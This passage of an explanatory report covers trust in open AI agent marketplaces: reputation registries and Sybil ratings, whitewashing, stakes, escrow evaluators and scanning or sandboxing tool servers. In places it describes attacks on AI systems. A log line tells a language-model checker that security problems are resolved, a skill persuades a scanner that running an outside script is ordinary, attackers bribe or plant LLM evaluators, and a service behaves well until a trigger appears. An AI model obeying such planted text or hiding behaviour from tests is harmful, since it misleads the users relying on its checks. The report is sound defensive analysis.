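Anyone who reads the registry can stop that trick by ignoring values outside the scale. The attacker must then submit many ratings at the maximum. Suppose an agent has n ratings with average m, and the attacker wants to raise the average to t by adding k ratings of the highest value, max. The new average must reach the target:

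(n·m + k·max)/(n + k) ≥ t

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with k gives

k(max − t) ≥ n(t − m)

so the smallest number that works is

k = n(t − m)/(max − t), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings that average 70 out of 100 needs 20 × 20/10 = 40 false ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. At the median fee, these cost 11 cents on Base and $2.20 on Ethereum. An agent with 1,000 honest ratings at the same average would need 2,000 false ones, which would still cost only $5.40 on Base. Most agents in the registry have so few ratings that one false rating is enough, so the median costs in the table are the price of a single record.

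A better formula helps less than one might expect. If those 20 ratings were 14 good reports and 6 bad ones, the beta estimate would be 0.68, and raising it to 0.90 would take 48 false reports instead of 40. The study recommends replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which would make a single absurd value harmless. But if all 20 honest ratings were below 90, 21 false ratings of 100 would lift the median to 100, fewer than the mean requires. Any formula that counts identities can be fooled for little money if new identities cost little. The study also proposes limiting how much each reviewer (one on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times) or each group of connected reviewers can contribute, which addresses the problem more directly.

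To judge whether such an attack is profitable, the researchers looked at what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of moving a score. Both sums are tiny, and the comparison leaves out the expense of doing the work. For the translation firm, however, the price of the job is the wrong measure, because a thief would want the supplier's prices and bank details, which could be worth thousands of times more.

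### Ratings without a transaction behind them

About 99% of the records contain neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have left these out, so the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the type of payment used by x402, a common way for agents to pay per request. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The rest isn't necessarily false, since some services are free and clients can pay in other ways, but a reader can't tell which reviewers used the service.

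Letting reviewers attach evidence doesn't help much either, because the registry never verifies it. On Base, 92.6% of the records that claimed a payment came from reviewers flagged as Sybil, the same share as among records with no evidence. Requiring a verified payment would make a false rating more expensive, but if the attacker owns the service being paid, the added cost would be less than the payment.

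### How good is the evidence of Sybil reviewers?

The study's flagged shares depend on the assumption that reviewers whose funding traces back to the same account belong to one group, even across blockchains. Every new account on a blockchain needs some of that blockchain's currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. The researchers traced each reviewer to the account that first sent it money, then to that account's first funder, and so on.

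Honest strangers can share a first funder too. Many people buy cryptocurrency from an exchange, which sends it from an ordinary account that also serves thousands of other customers. An employer might fund its staff's accounts, or an app might pay its users' first fees. The study leaves out funders that are smart contracts, on the grounds that these are usually shared infrastructure, but it describes no step that removes exchanges, which mostly pay from ordinary accounts. Following the chain back through several funders makes an innocent connection more likely. The flagged shares are therefore better read as the proportion of reviewers with a traceable link to another reviewer than as the proportion who are fake.

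The rule behind the flagged shares leaves out smart contracts, so it also misses some obvious cases. On Base, for example, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. The researchers linked the accounts in a separate analysis by tracing the payments through the contract to the operator, and the accounts' matching behaviour supports the link.

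Behaviour is also stronger evidence of coordination in other cases. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of the blockchain's feedback, and gave a score of 70 in most of them. They are very unlikely to be 20 independent customers, so the conclusion that a few parties produced most of the feedback there would still hold even if many of the other flags were wrong.

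It is less clear whether these parties meant to deceive anyone. For agents that also had unflagged feedback, the researchers compared scores with and without the flagged records. On Ethereum, the flagged records raised the median score by 11 points, and by nearly 16 for agents that offered a working service, which looks like sellers buying praise. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9 points, and on Base they hardly changed it. Some of this activity may come from automated tests, or from people who hope that a busy account will earn them a reward. A purchasing agent should still discount such ratings, but it should not conclude that every agent with flagged reviewers paid for its reviews.

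### Raw data for others to score

ERC-8004's plain average was never meant as a verdict. Ethereum's first draft, in August 2025, left scoring to outside services, and the later draft predicted that people would build reputation systems for reviewers. The contract calculates an average only if the reader supplies a list of reviewers to include. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* likewise makes each marketplace or insurer responsible for filtering and weighting the feedback it uses. On this view, the registry only records feedback publicly, so nonsense entries are not a flaw in its design.

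*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that the services the designers expected have yet to emerge. Filtering by tag doesn't make ratings comparable, because reviewers use the same tag with different scales. An outside scoring service works from the same records, so it can't add evidence of interactions that nobody recorded. One service, Helixa, does calculate its own score for agents on Base, but only its users benefit.

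Both positions are reasonable, and the difference matters mainly to someone who has no list of trusted reviewers. SATI gives the example of a monitoring company that regularly tests whether agents respond and publishes the results. A buyer who already trusts that company can read only its records, and a million false reviewers would make no difference. The translation firm could use the registry this way to check whether an agent is usually online. It would still need a reviewer who can judge Polish contracts, and choosing that reviewer is the same problem as choosing EigenTrust's starting participants.

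### Reputation carried from easy tasks to valuable ones

Even an honest score may be about the wrong job. The translation agent might have hundreds of good reports for restaurant menus and two for contracts. Xia and Wang study how much the menus should count. With one related task, their estimate is

score = (n·q + β·N·Q)/(n + β·N)

where n is the number of results on the task in question and q their average, N and Q are the same for the related task, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much to borrow. With two contracts averaging 0.5, fifty menus averaging 0.9 and β = 0.1, the score is (1 + 4.5)/(2 + 5) = 0.79.

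Borrowing results from another task helps when agents differ a lot, results on the task itself are scarce, and skill at one task tends to go with skill at the other. In a simulation with a single result for each agent and task, it reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40%. Xia and Wang also used published results from 14 real agents, built on models from around 2024, that did tasks in seven apps. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best agent overall. This small gain shrank to 0.01 when they repeated the comparison on harder tasks.

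The same borrowing lets an attacker build a record on easy tasks and use it to get valuable ones. Xia and Wang added an agent with perfect results in a note-taking app and no results in a phone app, two skills that usually go together. The system sent it the phone tasks, which it could not do, and the loss in competence rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale that ends at 1. One note-taking result was enough, because when n = 0 the formula becomes β·N·Q/(β·N), which equals Q. Limiting the number of easy results or lowering β therefore makes no difference. Attestation wouldn't help either, since the attacker's results are genuine.

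The proposed remedy is to borrow nothing for an agent that has never attempted the task. This reduced the attacker's gain to zero, although an attacker can get around the rule by deliberately failing one phone task, after which it needs 64 perfect results in note-taking to win the work. Adding the beta estimate's two imaginary reports to the formula would also help, by giving each score a starting value. A single borrowed result at β = 0.1 would then raise the score only from 0.50 to 0.52, and reaching 0.90 would take 80 of them. Completing 80 menus takes real effort, but it is still little work in exchange for access to confidential contracts.

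Xia and Wang consider only tasks that a program can check, which they say excludes translation. Reports on translators are opinions, often from clients who can't read one of the two languages. A good record of translating menus is some evidence that a service can translate contracts well, but hardly any evidence that it will keep a contract secret, because menus contain nothing worth stealing.

### Stars, downloads and upvotes

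When an agent finds no ratings, it may use popularity instead. Chard and colleagues measured how well that works on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They had a language model grade three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters for qualities such as sound reasoning and good faith. The grades had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03) or with karma, the site's running total of approval (0.02). The worst-graded agents had a median karma of 117 and the best-graded 116. A second model regraded some of the comments and gave largely similar grades.

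Comments on a social network are very different from tool servers, and the grades measured quality, not security. But the result agrees with Kraishan's census, which found no relation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code. Stars are also easy to fake, as the accounts behind the fraudulent exchange servers showed, and download counts include automated and repeated installations.

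When a service has many genuine users, somebody is more likely to notice a visible fault. A large user base offers much less protection against hidden faults, as the attack on the popular event-stream package showed. The translation server appears in no registry and has few users, and the firm can infer little from that low count except that other users are unlikely to report a problem first.

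## Disposable identities, deposits and escrow

Suppose the purchasing agent finds an honest score for the translation agent, based on real customers. The score is a reason to expect good conduct only if the operator would lose something by ruining it. An operator who can register again tomorrow under another name loses little. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that disposable identities cause most failures of accountability online, and that anonymity itself does much less harm.

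### Why honest newcomers pay for free names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much a community loses when new names are free. In its model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each period and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see how each name has behaved. In every period some players leave, the same number of new ones arrive, and a few players cheat by mistake.

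If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated last time. A cheater then gains an extra 1 unit of payoff now but loses about 2 at the next meeting, so almost everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, a cheater can keep the gain and come back as a newcomer. The community can remove that gain only by treating newcomers worse than established members. This also hurts honest newcomers, because the community can't tell them from returning cheaters.

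One alternative is for everybody to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. This would spare the newcomers, but a single mistake or one malicious player would then bring down the whole community. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers pay their dues. If a share α of the players is new in each period, the average gain per player falls from 1 to

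1 − α/(2 − α)

This is about 0.95 when a tenth of the players are new and 0.86 when a quarter are, so a young market full of newcomers loses the most. The model assumes an accurate public record of conduct, which the ERC-8004 registries do not provide. It also pairs players at random, whereas a purchasing agent chooses whom to deal with. Where buyers can choose, newcomers may pay their dues through lower prices, as new sellers did on eBay. But a discount doesn't make the contract safer. The firm would do better to give a new translator a harmless job first, even though Friedman and Resnick find that starting small wastes more value than a discount.

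They also consider charging for each name. A fee lets members trust newcomers, because a cheater who takes a new name has to pay again, but it is hard to set when some players are richer than others. In their example, a tenth of the players are new in each period, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. A fee that outweighs a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating would be a loss of more than 100 to a poor player, who can expect to gain only about 10 from the whole membership and so would not join.

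### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an operator who must decide in each period whether to stay honest or to take what customers have entrusted to it and start again. In simplified form, the operator stays honest as long as

G ≤ V − V₀ + R + S

G is the one-time gain from cheating, V is the value of continuing honestly with the current reputation, V₀ is the value of starting again, R is the cost of resetting, and S is any deposit lost. R is small when new names are cheap. If a new name also attracts customers quickly, V₀ is close to V and little remains on the right-hand side to deter cheating.

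The table applies this to an operator with no stake, using the proportions from the paper's numerical examples, scaled to dollars. The operator earns a 6% fee on the value customers entrust to it each month and could steal 70% of that value. It values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. After a reset, customers would entrust it with only $100 a month.

| | Small reputation | Large reputation |
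|---|---|---|
| Value entrusted each month | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Gain from cheating (G) | $1,400 | $5,600 |
| Value of present reputation (V) | $1,200 | $4,800 |
| Value of starting again (V₀) | $54 | $54 |
| Cost of resetting (R) | $500 | $500 |
| Total cost of cheating (V − V₀ + R) | $1,646 | $5,246 |
| Better choice for the operator | Stay honest | Cheat |

The operator's reputation and the amount it could steal are both four times as large, but the cost of resetting stays the same. In this example, the small operator stayed honest only because of that cost. Cheating becomes the better choice once customers entrust the operator with more than about $4,460 a month.

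In this example, a growing reputation increases the temptation to steal because each dollar entrusted every month is worth 60 cents in future fees and 70 cents to a thief. If the operator were more patient and valued a dollar next month at 95 cents today, the future fees would be worth $1.20, and growth would reduce the temptation. The fees and thefts in these examples are assumptions, not measurements of any market. In the full model, reputation also changes with the quality of the work, and customers respond to both the score and the amount of evidence behind it.

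The model also implies that a marketplace loses much of its power to deter cheating if it averages one theft into a thousand good reviews. The operator's score drops only slightly and its long record survives, so a cheater may do better by keeping the old name than by taking a new one. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally profitable in fewer situations when misconduct forces the operator to start over with no record.

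### What else can hold an operator to account

Four arrangements can increase what an operator loses by misbehaving or limit what the customer loses. Stakes and insurance set money aside in case the operator misbehaves, and escrow holds the payment until someone has accepted the work. The fourth arrangement ties the service to a person or firm that customers can take to court.

| Arrangement | Work never arrives | Translation is poor | Firm can prove a leak | Nobody notices a leak | Cost to honest operators |
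|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Operator loses it, if the rules say so | Only if a judge can tell | Operator loses up to the deposit | No effect | Money locked up |
| Escrow | Refund | Refund if the evaluator notices | Usually too late | No effect | Delay, and the risk of wrongful refusal |
| Insurance | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Pays up to a limit | No effect | Premiums and checks |
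| Legal identity | Claim in court | Claim in court | Claim in court | No effect | Loss of privacy, paperwork |

### How a stake works

A stake goes through four steps.

1. The operator deposits money with a marketplace or in a program on a blockchain. The deposit has to stay there long enough for customers to discover misconduct. It also has to grow with the amount of business, because an operator who cheats a hundred customers at once would otherwise lose a single deposit.

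2. A customer complains. To discourage false complaints, the rules can require the customer to put down a deposit too. Suppose the judges wrongly uphold one false complaint in ten, and the winner receives an $800 stake. A false complaint then brings in $80 on average, so a deposit of about $90 makes it unprofitable. A competitor who wants to ruin the operator might still pay, and an honest victim with weak evidence might not dare to.

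3. Somebody judges the complaint. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to deposits partly because deposits need a central authority for this step. A blockchain can enforce the verdict, but it can't supply one. As Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, point out, it cannot determine by itself whether a model's reasoning is correct or whether information is true. Some systems use juries whose members post stakes of their own. Kleros, for example, selects jurors in proportion to their stakes, so nobody gains influence by dividing the same money among many false identities.

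4. If the complaint succeeds, the operator loses some or all of the stake. The rules may pay it to the victim or destroy it. Destroying it removes the reward for false complaints, but leaves the victim with nothing.

In the example with the large reputation, a stake of $800, or 10% of the value entrusted, would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. If locking up a dollar costs the operator 3 cents a month, the stake reduces the value of honest business by $240 but raises the total cost of cheating to about $5,800, just above the gain of $5,600.

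This works only if cheating always comes to light. Copying a contract leaves the original where it was, so the firm may never learn of a leak or be able to trace it to the translator. If customers can prove only a share q of such thefts, the condition for honesty becomes roughly

G ≤ q(V − V₀ + R + S)

If q is 5%, the stake would have to be about $107,000. At 3% a month, locking that up would cost the operator $3,200 a month, and the operator earns only $480 in fees. If nobody can ever prove the theft, no stake is large enough.

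Large stakes therefore shut out honest small operators, much as high entry fees do. A big company can easily post $107,000, but a good translator working alone probably can't, so the size of a deposit is better evidence of wealth than of honesty. Gatta and colleagues find that stakes also give the operators who stay less reason to invest in the quality that attracts customers, because each additional customer brings in less profit when part of the fee goes on financing a deposit. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it.

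Checks backed by stakes were one purpose of ERC-8004's validation registry, which *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found nobody using.

### Escrow and its evaluator

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification, proposes a standard form of escrow for agents. If the purchasing agent used it, the job would run as follows.

1. The purchasing agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and an evaluator, who will decide whether the work is acceptable. It and the translation agent agree on a price.
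2. The purchasing agent pays the price into the escrow program. From then on it can't take the money back by itself, which protects the translator.
3. The translation agent submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash of the file.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, and the program pays the translator, or rejects it, and the firm gets its money back. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can trigger the refund.

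The evaluator's decision can't be appealed. The evaluator can be the customer, a third party or another program. If the firm evaluates the work itself, it could reject a good translation to avoid paying and still keep it. It might also accept a bad translation, because it can't read the Polish original. A third party who reads Polish could judge the work better, but would have to see the confidential contract, so the firm would have to trust a second stranger.

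Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, tested how much an escrow's payments depend on the evaluator. They ran the ERC-8183 escrow on their own machines with a task that has exactly one right answer, computing a document's hash. When the evaluator was a single account that could decide freely, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. The researchers scripted the evaluator's behaviour, so the results show which errors the escrow allows, not how often they happen. Requiring an automatic check stopped the wrong payments, but half the correct submissions still went unpaid because the provider could not run the check itself. When the provider was allowed to run it, the escrow paid for all 16.

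No program can check a legal translation that way, so an agent would probably use a language model as the evaluator. Sun and colleagues had 14 models judge 120 answers, of which people had already rated 48 as good enough. One of the better small models, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 poor answers and failed to approve 19 of the 48 good ones. Larger current models may well do better.

Adding more evaluators didn't reliably help. A pair of models that both had to agree approved 17 poor answers. With a third model and a majority vote, that number doubled to 34. With a third model and a unanimous vote it fell to 13, but more good answers went unapproved. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. If n evaluators' errors have a correlation of ρ, they average out only as well as

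n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine evaluators are worth 1.8.

Evaluators can also be dishonest. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to corrupt an evaluation. A provider can bribe the evaluator or secretly run it, and an attacker can fill the pool of candidates with false identities or insert a chosen evaluator at the moment of assignment. Crapis and colleagues advise using reputation or staking for valuable jobs. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant proposed that evaluators post a stake, wait through a warm-up period before serving, and receive jobs at random so that the client can't choose a friendly evaluator.

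Sun and colleagues calculate how large such a stake must be. If an attacker stands to gain g and has to buy t approvals, and each false approval costs the evaluator its stake with probability q, bribery stops paying when the stake b satisfies

b > g/(tq)

If an attacker would gain $6,000 by getting three evaluators to approve bad work, each evaluator needs a stake above $4,000 when half of all false approvals lead to a penalty, and above $40,000 when only one in twenty does. These figures assume that the attacker doesn't get the lost stakes back and that unbribed evaluators reject bad work. Stakes don't protect against an attacker who fools the evaluators instead of bribing them.

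Sun and colleagues compared 12 agent systems and standards and found that none fully guaranteed that approved work met the agreed terms. Seven gave a limited guarantee under extra conditions, and five gave none. The five include x402 and AP2, which authorise payments without checking the work.

Escrow protects only the price of the job, perhaps $50 for a translation. A thief can deliver an excellent translation, collect the $50 and then sell the supplier's prices.

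### Insurance

Insurance spreads rare losses over many customers. If one job in a thousand leads to a provable loss of $5,000, a premium of about $5 per job plus the insurer's costs covers it, and no operator has to lock up $5,000. Insurance could suit small operators better than a stake for this reason. An insurer would also have reason to examine operators before covering them, and could do so more thoroughly than an agent in the middle of a task.

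Friedman and Resnick cite moral hazard as insurance's main drawback in online trade. People who don't bear a loss take less care to avoid it. A fully insured customer may stop checking whom it deals with, and an operator whose insurer pays for mistakes may make more of them. Insurers usually respond by requiring deductibles and by raising premiums after a claim, but an operator can escape a higher premium by changing its name unless the insurer knows who is behind it. Insurers also find it hard to set premiums for agents with short records.

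### A person or firm behind the name

Conventional marketplaces often know who their sellers are because they can ask for business papers and a verified bank account. A seller they exclude can't easily return, which raises R in the model, and lawsuits add a loss that may exceed any deposit. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for open networks. Their design links an agent's code and blockchain identity to a responsible user, so that an operator can't escape blame by replacing the code. So far they have built a prototype to measure the overhead of the identity checks, but not a full system to collect evidence or punish misconduct.

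Unlike the other arrangements, a confidentiality agreement with a registered translation company would let the firm sue for the whole loss if the Polish contract leaked. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker if the company is abroad, has no assets or can dissolve itself cheaply. A lawsuit may also cost more than the loss, and it requires the same proof of a leak as forfeiture of a stake.

Requiring legal names also excludes honest operators who have no registered business or can't produce documents that a foreign marketplace accepts. Others have good reasons to keep their work separate from their name, and customers may want privacy too. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function if members had to identify themselves.

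They propose a compromise in which each person can obtain only one pseudonym in a given market. The operator creates a new key and sends it to an intermediary in disguised form, together with proof of its real identity. The intermediary checks that the operator has never had a pseudonym in that market, then signs the disguised key without seeing the key itself. The operator removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid. Customers can see that the pseudonym is its holder's only one in that market, but even the intermediary doesn't know whose it is. Ford and Strauss suggest a version without identity papers, in which people collect their single pseudonym in person at a public gathering.

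A pseudonym of this kind stops whitewashing without a fee, so it doesn't favour the rich. But a cheated customer still has nobody to sue, and a determined cheat can borrow the identities of friends or employees. Somebody also has to decide how large a market one name should cover. If it covers only legal translation, an operator banned for leaking contracts can start afresh in bookkeeping. A name that covers every kind of service keeps the ban in force everywhere, but it also makes the operator's whole record visible in every market.

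## Inspecting and testing a service before use

Deposits, escrow and lawsuits take effect only after something has gone wrong. The purchasing agent can also examine the two translation services before it gives either one the contract. How much it learns depends on whether it can read a service's code, run that code or only send requests to the service. The safest place to run unfamiliar software is a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to anything of value.

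| Examination | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the manifest and code | Hidden instructions, known malware, permissions that don't fit the task | Code the program downloads later, or what a remote operator really runs |
| Running a local server in a sandbox | Which files it opens, where it connects and what it returns | Behaviour that the trial doesn't trigger |
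| Sending test calls to a remote service | Whether its answers are right and whether it asks for more than it needs | What the operator does with the data |

The translation tool server comes as a package, so the purchasing agent can read its code and run it. With the translation agent, the purchasing agent can only read the agent card and send test requests. Remote tool servers often allow even less. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports an attempt in June 2025 to contact 179 servers from two registries. Only 76 could be reached, and 63 of those required a login before listing their tools. A login protects customers' data, but it keeps an agent from reading the tool descriptions until it has an account.

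### Pattern scanners and language-model scanners

A pattern scanner searches text and code for fixed patterns that may indicate harm, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it misses anything its rules don't describe, especially a harmful request in ordinary English. Other scanners have a language model read the material and judge whether it fits the service's stated purpose. Many products combine the two methods.

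*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Public marketplaces already use four of the six. In the table, recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner blocked, and precision is the share of blocked skills that were malicious.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision | Harmless skills blocked |
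|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner (patterns) | 7.4% | 100% | 0% |
| skillscan-security (patterns) | 85.1% | 70.4% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner (patterns only) | 36.1% | 81.8% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 88.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 86.4% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 93.8% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 95.7% | 6.3% |
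| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 82.2% | 30.8% |

Adding a language model helped a lot, but a bigger model was not always better. skill-vetter blocked five times as many harmless skills with GPT-5.4 as with the small open model Qwen3.6. The language-model scans took between 20 seconds and five minutes and cost at most 55 cents per skill, so an agent can run one in the middle of a task.

Most false alarms came from operations that can be dangerous but are often necessary. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent an access key to the company that had issued the key. Such warnings are common in practice. SkillSpector advises against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills in the reports Yang and colleagues collected.

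Precision also depends on how common malicious services are. If a share π of services is malicious, and a scanner has recall r and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless services, then

precision = πr/(πr + (1 − π)f)

In the test, 60% of the skills were malicious. If the true share were 1%, an agent that scanned 10,000 services with the best setting in the table would block 93 of the 100 malicious services but also about 620 harmless ones, so only 13% of its warnings would be right. *SkillGate* (2026) found a similarly high rate of false warnings in a test where 9.1% of the files were malicious. One pattern scanner, at its best setting, flagged 261 of 1,500 harmless files, and about four in five of its warnings were false.

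A clean result would be more informative. Of the roughly 9,300 services that passed, only 7 would be malicious, or less than 0.1%. This assumes the scanner performs as well on unfamiliar services as it did in the test.

### How results vary between studies

That assumption is doubtful. Two other studies also tested skill-scanner, the Cisco product in the table, without a language model. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it caught 91% of malicious skills (73 of 80) but flagged 55% of harmless ones (33 of 60). In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), it caught only 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones. The studies used different settings and rules for what counted as a detection, which probably explains much of the gap. A buyer who reads that a scanner catches 91% of malicious skills should therefore ask which skills it was tested on and at what setting.

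*MaliciousSkillBench* also trained a simple classifier on the words in known malicious skills. On skills from sources it had not seen before, the classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

Scanners also give conflicting verdicts. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. Of these, 1,629 were flagged by exactly two scanners and only 33 by all five. An agent that rejected every skill flagged by any scanner would lose many good ones, while an agent that rejected only what all five flagged would reject almost nothing.

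The results for tool servers are worse. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that a scanner called mcp-scan detected only four of the 120 malicious servers built for the study. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested two other scanners on 130 servers with known security flaws and 130 without. One scanner, which sent probes to the running server, missed 63.8% of the flawed servers and flagged 43.1% of the sound ones. The other used a language model to judge the tool descriptions. It flagged 24.6% of the sound servers and missed 73.1% of the flawed ones, largely because the flaws were in the code and the descriptions gave no sign of them.

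### Hostile text and the model that reads it

A language model that checks for hostile text has to read it, and the text may influence its verdict. *When MCP Servers Attack* gives the example of a server that returns a genuine system log with a line added at the end stating that any security problems in the log have already been resolved. A model checking the log for problems may treat that line as true.

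A plausible explanation can be enough to make a model miss a threat. Yang and colleagues describe a video-summarising skill that told users to copy a script from an outside website and run it, supposedly because the skill needed an extra program. One model treated this as an ordinary installation step and reported no threat.

In 64% to 90% of their misses, the scanners that used a language model found the malicious content but rated the danger too low or dismissed the finding. When skill-vetter dismissed a finding, the most common reason was that the skill contained instructions but no program to carry them out. The fake Paperclip skills worked through instructions alone.

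The scanners' verdicts also varied between runs. Yang and colleagues ran each language-model scanner three times with Qwen3.6. On one set of skills from real marketplaces, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed for 64% of the skills and skill-vetter's for 33%. Changes were much rarer on most other sets. An agent that scans a skill only once may therefore get a verdict that a second scan would reverse.

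Better instructions to the model fixed some of these errors. Yang and colleagues instructed skill-vetter, among other things, to consider whether a sensitive operation serves the skill's purpose. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms on 150 new harmless skills fell from 66 to 9, and it also missed fewer malicious skills. But on a different collection of 154 malicious skills, the improved version missed 32.

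The purchasing agent holds the contract and can send email, so it should have a separate model, with no tools or secrets, read the suspicious text and return only a verdict. Hostile text could still trick that model into wrongly passing the service, so the agent shouldn't trust a service just because it passed.

### A sandboxed trial

Running a server can expose problems that a code scanner misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The scanner found problems in only two because it could not analyse the other seven, which were written in JavaScript. Running the servers in a sandbox revealed problems in all nine. A trial of the translation package could have seven steps.

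1. The agent sets up a disposable virtual machine with no real credentials, no customer files and no connection to the firm's network. It does this before starting the server, because malware can run at launch. Some scanners, including mcp-scan, have to start a server to read its tool descriptions, so they belong inside the sandbox too.

2. It plants false secrets, such as a made-up password in the program's settings and a fake list of bank accounts in the documents folder. Each one is unique, so a leak can be traced to the place it came from. Some are only markers to look for in the server's output and network traffic. Others raise an alarm when somebody uses them, such as a login to an empty account that the firm monitors.

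3. It starts recording which files the server opens, which programs it starts and which machines it contacts. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox of this kind, with a process monitor and a logger for outgoing requests.

4. It calls the tools with realistic inputs, in this case an invented Polish contract with an invented supplier.

5. It compares what the server did with what its manifest declares. A tool that only translates text has no reason to open the list of bank accounts. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) applies this comparison to file access, using fake credentials and checking what each tool returns against the operation it declares.

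6. It repeats the same requests under different apparent identities. It can change the computer's name, language, location and date, and make one machine look like a student's and another like a law firm's. It should send each request several times, because a language model's answers vary anyway. A difference that persists is a warning sign.

7. It deletes the machine but keeps watching the false secrets, because a thief may wait weeks before using them.

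*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this, although it doesn't vary the apparent identity. On 30 sample programs with known behaviour, the system detected 16 of the 18 problems and raised no false alarms. Of 91 popular projects related to MCP, only 35 ran. The others failed to build, start or respond in time, often because they needed particular software or credentials. An agent that rejected every server it couldn't test would rule out most of these projects.

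Tan and colleagues then ran the working servers again with more thorough calls, and 33 of the 35 completed the second trial. For 12 of those servers, planted values appeared in text that the agent's model would read. Some had only repeated the agent's own input in an error message, so this doesn't prove that the servers were malicious or even flawed. But one returned a planted value from its private settings, where a real server might keep a password.

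The comparison of declared and observed network use gave mixed results.

| | Contacted or tried to contact the network | No sign of network use |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest suggests network use | 5 servers | 14 servers |
| Manifest doesn't suggest it | 4 servers | 10 servers |

The four servers in the lower left deserve a closer look, although an incomplete description is a more likely explanation than an attack. A short trial can leave much untested, as with the 14 servers in the upper right, whose network functions may need a login or a particular request. Tan and colleagues warn that their system detects a leaked value only if it appears in a readable or lightly disguised form, so a clean result doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

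With a remote service, the agent can't record files or connections on the operator's machine, but it can still plant a secret in the invented contract, such as an email address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has used or passed on the contract. Getting no message is much weaker evidence that the contract stayed private, because most thieves would sell the prices without writing to the supplier.

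### What 300 clean calls can establish

Suppose a service fails on each call with probability p, and each call is independent of the others. The chance of n calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a service completes 300 test calls without a failure, an agent can put an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate, because a service that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. Thirty calls without a failure give a bound of only about 10%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000.

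If the translation agent charged a dollar a page, 300 one-page tests would cost six times as much as a $50 contract, and someone who reads Polish would have to check the results. One error in 300 pages would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%, which might be acceptable for translation quality, but one use of a planted password would be reason enough to reject the service.

The bound covers only failures that the tester can detect. For example, 300 good translations don't show whether the operator kept copies. The calls must also be independent, and sending the same page 300 times is closer to one test than to 300.

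Above all, the later calls must resemble the tests. Even a service that betrays one customer in a thousand at random has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials. One that waits for a certain date, a chosen victim or valuable data can pass any number of trials that don't include its trigger. Its chance of betrayal, p, is zero during the trial but may be close to one when the real contract arrives. The fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp, for example, would have passed every test.

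Realistic trials reduce this gap, but making more calls of the same kind or scanning the same files again does not. An operator will realize that somebody is testing the service if a new account sends an obviously fake contract, so the agent should use the account it will later use for real work and a document that looks worth stealing. If a local program uses the machine's clock to delay harmful behavior until a certain day, changing the date in the sandbox may also expose it.

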